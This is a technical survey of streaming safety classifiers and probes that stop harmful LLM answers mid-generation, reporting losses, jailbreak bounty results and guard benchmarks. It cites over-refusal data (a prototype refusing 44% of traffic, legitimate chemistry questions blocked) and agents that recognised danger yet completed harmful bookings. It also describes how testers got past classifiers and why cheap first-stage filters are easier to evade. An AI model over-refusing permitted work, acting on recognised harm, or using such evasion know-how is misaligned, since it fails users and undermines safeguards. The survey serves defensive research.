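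When the researchers showed models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed, models in reasoning mode said to stop in 90% to 97% of the dangerous tasks. When acting as agents, the same models carried out the harmful action in 18% to 51% of those tasks. In 81% to 89% of these failures, the model had said to stop when asked separately. The agents often wrote down the danger in their reasoning and then confirmed the booking anyway. The Claude and GPT models tested caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, although some also left many harmless tasks unfinished.

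Zhou and colleagues also tried a check much like rethinking. They copied runs of a DeepSeek agent just before the final click and asked one copy of each whether it should carry out the action. The question reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it. The question worked better when the client's details were on the current screen. The agent said to stop in only 2% to 14% of dangerous tasks when it had read them earlier in an email.

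Training may be able to connect a model's recognition of harm to refusal. Chua and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B so that the patterns for harmfulness and refusal became active together, both in the prompt and in the answer. Average attack success fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, compared with 15.7% after ordinary refusal training on the same data. But training on the prompt patterns alone reduced harm by a similar amount, so the result doesn't show that the model learned to act on harm it recognised partway through an answer.

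### When to check and who runs the check

Checks have to continue throughout the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless cases overlapped in the header's hidden states right after the prompt and became easier to separate as the answer grew. If checks run every 100 tokens, harm that begins just after one check can continue for almost 100 tokens before the next. The probe needs little enough computation to run more often, but frequent rethinking would slow generation considerably.

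For agents, Zhang and colleagues suggest inserting the header just before each action. But the DeepSeek result shows that good timing isn't enough, because the check also has to combine facts from much earlier in the task.

The serving software must run these checks, because it normally supplies the header and the model would not normally write one in the middle of an answer. The probe also needs access to hidden states, so in practice the company hosting the model has to run it. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can turn the checks off.

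The host also has to retest the probe after changing the model. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data, the probe still stopped more than 99% of Gemma's answers that began with 100 harmful tokens. But 200 steps raised the success rate of the AutoDAN attack from 2% to 42%.

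## A classifier that scores every token as it is written

The header probe checks an answer at intervals, but a classifier can also score the answer after every token. Anthropic built one that does this to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes the system. An input classifier checks the user's request before the model replies, and an output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. Either one can block the exchange.

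The system targets universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model past its safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a person without training would need detailed, reliable answers to almost all of their questions.

The name comes from the "constitution", a list of rules in plain English for what is allowed and forbidden. For example, the chemistry rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each rule, and software then translated and reworded them to add variety. Adding the examples of allowed content improved the detection of jailbreaks by more than 40%.

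### Predicting the whole answer from its beginning

The output classifier is itself a language model. An added component, the value head, turns its hidden state after each token into a score between 0 and 1. Each training answer has a single label $c$, which is 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Nobody marks the token where the harm begins. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability, after $t$ tokens, that the whole answer is harmful, the loss is

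$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[-c \log p_t - (1-c)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

The sum rewards the classifier for predicting the final label correctly at every position. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and it keeps the classifier close to a normal language model.

The classifier therefore learns to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. If 30% of the training answers that share an opening turn out to be harmful, its best prediction after that opening is about 0.3. The score can pass the threshold before any harmful text appears, or some way after it starts. *TRACE* (2026), which trains a similar detector on whole-answer labels, notes that a threshold crossing does not establish where harmful content begins.

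### The current score and the running maximum

Sharma and colleagues considered two ways to get $p_t$ from the value head's scores $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, using either the current score, $s_t$, or the highest score so far. The highest score better matches how a product uses the classifier, because the product cannot take back a decision to stop an answer, even if later scores are low.

If the second token in a five-token answer were the only one to score above the threshold of 0.5, the product would stop after that token.

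| Prediction used in training | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Loss if the answer is harmless | Loss if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.34 | 9.72 |
| Running maximum | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.77 | 4.35 |

If the answer is harmless, the high score at token 2 is a false alarm that would have cut off the rest of the text, and the running maximum nearly triples the loss. If the answer is harmful, the classifier has correctly flagged it at token 2, and the running maximum more than halves the loss because the low scores that follow no longer raise it.

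The running maximum also makes training less stable. In the example, the last four terms of the loss all depend on the score at token 2, so the scores at tokens 3 to 5 receive no correction at all. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one prediction to the other:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0, rises steadily, and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Halfway through this rise, the prediction at token 3 would be 0.35. Every position receives corrections early in training, when the scores are still poor, and by the end the loss matches how the product stops answers.

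A running maximum does not add up small risks across tokens. The detector in *TRACE* gives each token a risk $q_i$ and combines these risks as $R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$, which, like the running maximum, can never fall. Fifty tokens with a risk of 0.01 each would leave the running maximum at 0.01 but bring $R_t$ to about 0.39. But a long harmless answer also accumulates risk unless the detector keeps $q_i$ very close to zero.

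Scoring every token reduced accuracy somewhat. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, classifiers that labeled text by predicting the next word did better than classifiers with a value head. The researchers used next-word prediction for the input classifier, but chose the value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler.

### The prototype and its 405 invited testers

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system. For the prototype, they trained both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard the same model. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part. Based on usage logs, they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic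 speaks of over 3,000 hours.

A language model graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, though one had seemed to because of a fault in the software around the classifier. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. No report contained more than five answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports.

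The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter this strict will block many attacks even if it separates dangerous from harmless text poorly, so the trial is weak evidence about what a usable system could stop.

Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed by the choice of goal. A jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still, in Willison's view, reveal concerning gaps. Sharma and colleagues' case for the goal rests on how small failures compound. In their illustrative model, a weapon takes $N$ steps, and a person with an unguarded model completes each with a probability of 95%. With the classifiers in place, the person gets full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the other 40%, where the chance of success is only 50%. The average per step is then

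$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Over ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 60% to about 7%. But this calculation treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, with no retries. If one step is much harder than the rest, a jailbreak that gets an answer for only that step could provide most of the help a person needs.

### What the output classifier added

To measure the effect of each part of the prototype, Sharma and colleagues reran a random sample of the testers' prompts. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with its safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

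The input classifier, which acts before the model has written anything, accounts for 12 of the 13.5 points of improvement. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks. This comparison favours the input classifier because it had the first chance at every attack. The output classifier alone might have caught many of the same attacks, but the study gives no figure for this.

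### The later system

The second version covered only chemical weapons. It used smaller classifiers, trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with many more harmless examples and recalibrated thresholds. The guarded model blocked over 95% of computer-generated jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The test graded complete answers. When the researchers cut each answer where the output classifier would have stopped it, the cut came too late in only 1.17% of attempts.

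Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. The rise was not statistically significant, but a sample of this size cannot rule out a real increase of about that much. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. Most of the text they processed came from users, because requests and attached material averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600.

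The false stops mainly affected people with legitimate chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. They also blocked 3.4% of real conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. The problem has persisted. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut switches to a less capable model on biology questions by about 85%.

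In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had some advantages over a real attacker, since an automated grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, a system with normal refusal rates should not get credit for the prototype's record.

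### Judging the question and the answer together

The output classifier read only the answer, but the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. "Add the powder slowly and keep the mixture cold" could come from a dessert recipe or from instructions for an explosive. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It reads the request and then, with the request still in its context, reads the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes them. They found that an existing input classifier could do this without special training.

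Testers had eight questions, and the researchers counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. They found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to an older system with separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to one with an exchange classifier. The rate per query fell by more than half, but at the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced only about four, so chance could explain much of the difference.

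The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the two classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### Passing only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, and a small classifier can recognise many of them as harmless. In two-stage checking, a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. The first stage can afford many false alarms, since a false alarm costs only some extra computation. If the stages cost $C_1$ and $C_2$ per exchange, and a fraction $f$ goes on to the second, the average cost is

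$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

Cunningham and colleagues used a first stage about one-third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If $C_2$ is 1, the average compute per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Because so few exchanges reach the larger classifier, further reductions have to come mainly from the smaller one.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had pointed out a weakness in this arrangement in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which reported earlier experiments on prompts. An attacker who gets the first stage to classify an exchange as harmless never has to get past the second. A first stage that uses little compute can therefore perform almost as well as the full classifier on a fixed set of attacks and still be much easier to defeat for an attacker who targets it.

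### Probes averaged over 16 tokens

Cunningham and colleagues used linear probes to reduce the computation needed for the first stage. Their probe reads Claude's hidden states from all its layers at each ordinary token, without an inserted header. In their example using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about eight billion.

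A probe's raw output $z_t$ is a logit, positive when harm is more likely than not, and it can jump at a single odd word. During training, the researchers therefore averaged it over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 10. That one token alone would put the probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average logit is about −3.1, which corresponds to 4%. However, averaging delays detection. If an answer turns harmful and the logit goes from −4 to 4 and stays there, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero. In the team's tests, a window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

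When the probe runs in a product, an exponential moving average takes the window's place:

$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

This gives recent tokens the most weight, and the software has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

The loss is different as well. When a harmful and a harmless answer share the same innocent opening, a loss that counts every position equally pushes the prediction for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues wanted the probe to be free to call the opening harmless, so they weighted each position by how harmful the probe judged it:

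$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}$$

If the averaged logit is −4 at one position and 3 at another, the second gets 99.9% of the weight. A low score on the opening of a harmful answer therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a mistakenly high score accounts for nearly all of the loss on a harmless answer. The probe does less forecasting than the 2025 output classifier, and its score can stay low until evidence of harm appears in the text. For probes, this loss worked better than the running maximum and better than the gradual shift towards it.

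On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier rounds of testing, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost matching a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. An attack counted as stopped no matter how late the probe flagged it. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

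### Other evidence on probes

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes on requests to its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests hidden in prompts of up to about a million tokens. How well the probes worked depended heavily on how they combined the token scores.

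| Probe and way of combining its scores | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest point of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging scores over the whole text hides a short harmful passage among harmless text. Taking the maximum of a moving average finds the passage, but in a very long text it also picks up high scores on harmless passages. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did much better on this trade-off. Answers are far shorter than these prompts, so false peaks should be less of a problem for a streaming classifier, though the maximum can only rise as an answer gets longer.

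Averaging does not help when alarming words recur throughout a harmless passage. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) includes cases where most probes flagged innocent discussions of game strategy.

A simpler design checks only the opening. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe scored the average of the hidden states over the first few tokens of an answer, and a refusal replaced the answer if the score was too high. Across seven open models, this reduced the success rate of attacks that insert a compliant opening to 0%. The method cannot catch an answer that becomes harmful later.

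### The combined system

The final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, has a probe as its first stage and a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 as its second. The probe scores every exchange throughout the answer. When its score passes a threshold, the classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

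If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so a fairly confident negative score from the classifier can outweigh a mildly suspicious score from the probe.

Cunningham and colleagues tried the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%, so about five in 10,000 would end in a refusal. With a first stage that uses almost no computation, the average computation falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold saving the team reports. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

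| System | Computation, relative to separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage, small classifier first | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage, probe first | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

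Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the small 2025 sample and from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The team's rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The probe-based system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably real attempts to get dangerous information, so the share of harmless exchanges it stopped should be lower than 0.05%.

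Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of their jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four vulnerabilities in the same number of queries, so the result is encouraging but rests on very few events. The previous version's record is another reason for caution. No single jailbreak in the bounty programme got answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort.

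### Where the classifiers run

A separate classifier reads text, so a company can move it from one model to the next. But this first stage, like the header probe, needs retesting whenever its model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines how well a fixed probe still works after such updates.

The classifiers also work only if the company switches them on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that for 11 months the classifiers for biological weapons had not covered the company's exchanges with contractors.

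Anthropic has since added a check that runs after each response, too late to stop it partway. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. That false-alarm rate would be high for a system that ends answers, but here the user already has the full response, and the assessment includes a priority score for human review.

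## Teaching a guard where harm begins

Anthropic trained its output classifier with one label per answer, so nobody had to decide where the harm began. Other developers have tried to teach a guard to find the harm onset, their term for the first token at which an answer contains harmful content. A guard that found it exactly would let the reader see all the harmless text before it and none of the harmful text after it.

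Marking by hand where harm begins in thousands of answers is expensive, and people often disagree about the exact point. The Streaming Content Monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard 2.0 therefore learn mostly from software-generated token labels. StreamGuard forecasts how an unfinished answer is likely to end, so it doesn't need a marked starting point. NExT-Guard looks for warning signs inside an existing guard.

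### Labels from grammar

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) bases its labels on parts of speech. A language model split each answer into sentences and labelled each one as harmful or harmless. Software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. In "Find the victim's email address", this rule marks "email", a word that is innocent in most other sentences, so the guard has to learn from the context. The resulting dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 exchanges. Even in its harmful answers, only about a third of the words are labelled harmful.

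The researchers also tried two other ways of choosing the words. One compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored model gave each word. The other had GPT-4o mini delete as few words as possible to make the answer harmless. A guard trained on the grammar labels classified answers best, but this comparison scored only the verdict on each answer, so it doesn't show that the grammar labels were in the right places.

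The Streaming Content Monitor learns two tasks together. One component scores each token, and another scores the whole answer from its last token. Li and colleagues added a loss term that links them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c + c\,m)$$

Here $c$ is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and $m$ is the highest score of any single token. If $c$ is 0.9 and $m$ is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If $m$ rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The guard therefore learns that a harmful answer should contain at least one harmful token. The term is zero when $c$ is zero, so it doesn't reduce false alarms in an answer predicted to be harmless. Without this term, the largest version caught 92.4% of harmful answers instead of 97.2%.

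In use, only the token scorer runs. It stops the answer once it has flagged $k$ tokens, which need not be next to each other. Li and colleagues used $k = 4$ for their main results. As they raised $k$, the share of stops that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. The count never resets, so longer answers are more likely to be stopped by mistake. A guard that wrongly flagged one harmless token in 500 would reach four flags after about 2,000 tokens.

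### Labels from sampled endings

To find where harm begins, Alibaba's Qwen team took answers already labelled as harmful and made a prefix ending at each token (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). Several language models completed each prefix, and a guard that reads complete answers judged the results. If at least 85% of the completed answers were unsafe or controversial, the prefix passed the first check for being labelled harmful.

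Language models often write harmful endings to harmless openings, so the team added a second check. A much larger model judged the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what would come next. The onset is the first token at which both checks find harm. All earlier tokens get the label "safe", and all later ones get the label of the whole answer, which can be "unsafe" or "controversial". "Controversial" covers content that some products allow and others forbid. The guard treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

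Qwen3Guard-Stream learns these labels with a small classifier on top of a Qwen3 language model. It acts only after flagging two tokens in a row, so a single odd token can't end an answer. It also processes each token only once. The Qwen team compared this with sending the whole answer so far to an ordinary guard after every 32 tokens. For an answer of 1,024 tokens, the ordinary guard would read 32 + 64 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens, more than 16 times as many.

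### Answers with a built-in onset

A guard can learn from token labels without learning to read the answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) first trained HaloGuard 2.0, a guard from the company Astroware AI, on 478,532 answers, 144,721 of them harmful. In 97.8% of the harmful answers, the harm began with the first token. A guard can do well on such data by judging the user's request, because it rarely sees an answer that starts safely and then becomes harmful.

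To test whether this had happened, the researchers prepared 332 pairs of answers. Each pair answered the same request, but one answer turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. If it had simply been classifying the answers poorly, it should sometimes have flagged only the safe one. It never did, which suggests that it was reacting to the request, which both answers shared. In the harmful answers, it typically fired 40 tokens before the harm began.

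Lenin and colleagues then made 106,043 more training answers, giving every safe answer a harmful counterpart. For about half of the harmful answers, they generated a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. In training, tokens within 16 positions of the point where an answer turned harmful counted three times as much as the others. The same model wrote both answers in each pair. In an earlier attempt, different models had written the safe and harmful answers, and the guard's accuracy on matched pairs rose to 88% while its performance on public tests hardly changed. The guard had probably learned in part to recognise the two writing styles.

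The released guard averages the parameters of the original guard and a copy retrained on the new answers. Averaging improved overall accuracy but made the guard worse at detecting when an answer turns harmful partway through. In an earlier round of experiments, the retrained copy detected 72.6% of these onsets and the average of the two guards detected 47.6%, although the average did better on public tests. Lenin and colleagues therefore suggest giving the retrained copy more weight when catching harm early matters most.

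HaloGuard stops an answer if one token has a harm probability of at least 97.5% or two consecutive tokens have at least 70%. The single-token rule lets it act on harmful answers that are only a word or two long.

### Forecasts from sampled continuations

StreamGuard, the guard in *Predict, Don't React*, learns a probability for every prefix instead of a boundary. During training, language models write $M$ different continuations of a prefix, and a judge scores each completed answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The target for the prefix is the average score:

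$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} J\big(x,\ y_{\le t} \oplus \tilde{y}^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $J$ is the judge, $x$ is the request, $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix and $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$ is one of the continuations.

Take the prefix "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". Suppose that six of eight continuations give a dangerous procedure, while two say that the reader would need a licence and explain the law. The target is 6/8, or 0.75. If $V$ is the guard's prediction, the loss is

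$$-0.75 \log V - 0.25 \log(1 - V)$$

which is smallest when $V$ is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, StreamGuard would flag this prefix. Under the Qwen team's rule the prefix would be safe, because 75% is below the required 85%. Even if all eight continuations were harmful, the second check could still find nothing wrong with the words already written.

A forecast of 0.75 from eight samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 8}$, or about 0.15, so another eight samples might easily give 0.6 or 0.9. Kavumba and colleagues used 16 samples, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models, which lowers the error to about 0.11. Training the guard on many similar prefixes also averages out some of this noise. In a product, the guard needs no sampling because it predicts the score directly from the text.

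With one label per answer, as in Anthropic's classifier, the target for the prefix above would be either 0 or 1. Sampling gives each prefix a more precise target, but the forecast then depends on the models that write the continuations. On one test, Kavumba and colleagues' guard stopped 93.8% of harmful answers in time when only a small Llama model wrote the continuations, and 85.9% when only a small Qwen model did. If a product's own model refuses more often than the sampled models do, the forecasts will be too high.

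The targets belong to pieces of text rather than to token positions, which differ between model families, so Kavumba and colleagues could reuse them to train guards based on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models. These guards performed about as well as Llama versions of similar size.

### Warning signs in an existing guard

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that token labels are unnecessary because a guard that judges complete answers has to collect evidence of harm as it reads, so its hidden states should show where that evidence appears. The method passes the hidden states of Qwen3Guard's complete-answer version through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

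To choose the features, Fang and colleagues took a collection of safe and unsafe texts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then gave feature $j$ the score

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_{\text{safe}}}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of these activations and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A feature with means of 3 and 1 and standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5 scores 1. The method typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. At each new token, it multiplies each feature's activation by its score, adds up the results and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

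The method depends on an autoencoder, a base guard trained on more than a million examples, and labels for whole texts, although Fang and colleagues call it training-free. Its advantage is that a developer with a new safety policy could choose new features without relabelling any tokens. The method worked nearly as well on the ordinary Qwen3-8B language model, as long as it read the middle or later layers, so most of the information it uses seems to exist before any guard training.

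### Accuracy on shared tests

Researchers usually summarise a guard's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful answers that the guard flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A baseline for the F1 score on SafeRLHF, one of the public test sets, is 71.1%. A guard that flagged every answer would get that score, because 55.2% of the answers are harmful, so its precision would be 55.2% and its recall 100%.

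| Guard | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every answer | 71.1% | 72.9% | 65.3% | 55.7% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 59.8% | 83.4% | 80.4% | – |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B, strict | 64.6% | 85.9% | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 69.2% | 86.6% | 84.5% | 81.9% |
| NExT-Guard, 8B | 88.8% | 81.2% | 82.9% | – |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | 81.7% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

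These figures are roughly comparable because they come from the same public tests, although different teams ran them. The figures for the Streaming Content Monitor are from Fang and colleagues. Li and colleagues reported about 97% for it, but that is the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers, measured on held-out FineHarm answers, which resemble its training data.

On BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, all five guards score within about six points of one another. The large differences are on SafeRLHF, where three of the guards score below the baseline, probably because they apply a narrower definition of harm than the people who labelled that test. NExT-Guard scores about 25 points higher on SafeRLHF than the guard whose hidden states it reads. Fang and colleagues chose its features using the training portions of public safety datasets, so part of this gain may come from a closer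 match with how such datasets define harm.

HaloGuard's result is also probably inflated. Lenin and colleagues chose its thresholds on the six tests. Choosing them on one half and testing on the other lowered the average only slightly, to 83.3%. But they had also used the guard's mistakes on these tests to decide what new training answers to write. A blocklist kept exact copies of test answers out of training, but it does not remove that influence. Still, HaloGuard matches the best guards that read complete answers, and its model is a fifth to a tenth the size of theirs.

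Differences of one or two points mean little because the test labels are uncertain. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate version of HaloGuard, they attributed 19.4% to wrong test labels and 18.1% to disagreements about policy.

On average across all six tests, HaloGuard missed 19.5% of harmful answers and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones, but on WildGuardTest it missed 30.1% of harmful answers. A separate version for 17 languages missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Its main training data had no labels for where harm begins, so every harmful answer in that data counted as harmful from the first token.

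The published speeds are hard to compare because the test setups differ. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision across the guards they timed. The slowest took almost as long as Llama-3-8B takes to write one token. HaloGuard took 22.2 milliseconds per token to check one answer and 23.7 to check 64 at once, or 0.37 per answer, so most of the time for a single answer was fixed overhead. A guard that runs alongside the model adds delay only when its step takes longer than the model's.

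### When the guards fire

Under an F1 score, an answer counts as caught even if the guard flags only its last word. To measure timing, the Qwen team had people mark the first harmful sentence in each answer, because annotators seldom agreed on the exact token. Removing inconsistent cases left 813 harmful answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell inside the marked sentence in about 86% of them. The guard detected harm within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of 569 answers that included the model's reasoning, which is less orderly.

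Kavumba and colleagues ran StreamGuard on the same 813 answers and counted a stop as on time if it came before the marked sentence ended. They also measured false alarms on harmless answers to alarming-sounding questions from XSTest.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| StreamGuard, 1B | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
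| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard was compared directly with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which ran in strict mode throughout. At the largest size, StreamGuard stopped about 22 more answers on time, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. It missed fewer answers, while the two guards were late about equally often. The guards also differ in their base models and training data, so the result does not isolate the effect of forecasting.

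The test is also easier than it looks, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the answers. A guard that stopped every answer at its second token would be on time in almost every case, and only its false alarms would show that it was flawed. The test therefore barely measures how well a guard handles answers that begin safely and turn harmful later, where knowing the onset helps most.

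Fang and colleagues tested timing in more detail. They chose 300 benchmark answers in which the harmful passages were easy to locate. People marked the tokens with explicitly harmful content, and the first marked token counted as the onset. They then ran NExT-Guard, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the seven-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor on the answers and recorded where each guard first flagged harm. They divided this position by the length of the answer, so a first flag at token 50 of 200 counts as 25%.

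The distribution of NExT-Guard's stops closely matched that of the points where harm began. The two guards trained on token labels much more often stopped answers near the beginning, before the harmful content had appeared. Fang and colleagues conclude that token labels had taught these guards to react to individual keywords.

The test supports the claim that the two guards tend to fire early, but it does not show how accurate NExT-Guard is on individual answers. Suppose one answer has its onset at 20% and another at 60%. A guard that stopped the first at 60% and the second at 20% would match the distribution of onsets perfectly and be wrong both times. Relative positions also don't show how many tokens an error spans, because 5% is 5 tokens in a 100-token answer and 50 in a 1,000-token one. The test also selects easy cases, which leaves out answers where people would have disagreed about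 the onset.

Keywords are only one possible explanation for the early stops. HaloGuard's first version also fired well before the harm began, and the matched pairs suggest that the request caused this. In an intermediate version, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens, when the answer had little content. The Streaming Content Monitor may also have learned to predict harm, since its training included the verdict on the whole answer. In one example, it responded to the word "However", which came between a warning that poaching is illegal and instructions for doing it.

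Early firing also affects how to read the best-known figure for the Streaming Content Monitor, that it stops harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. FineHarm's harmful answers average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Stopping there is late if the harm began at word 10, but if the harm would have begun at word 150, the guard stopped the answer before it contained anything harmful.

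### Answers without a clear onset

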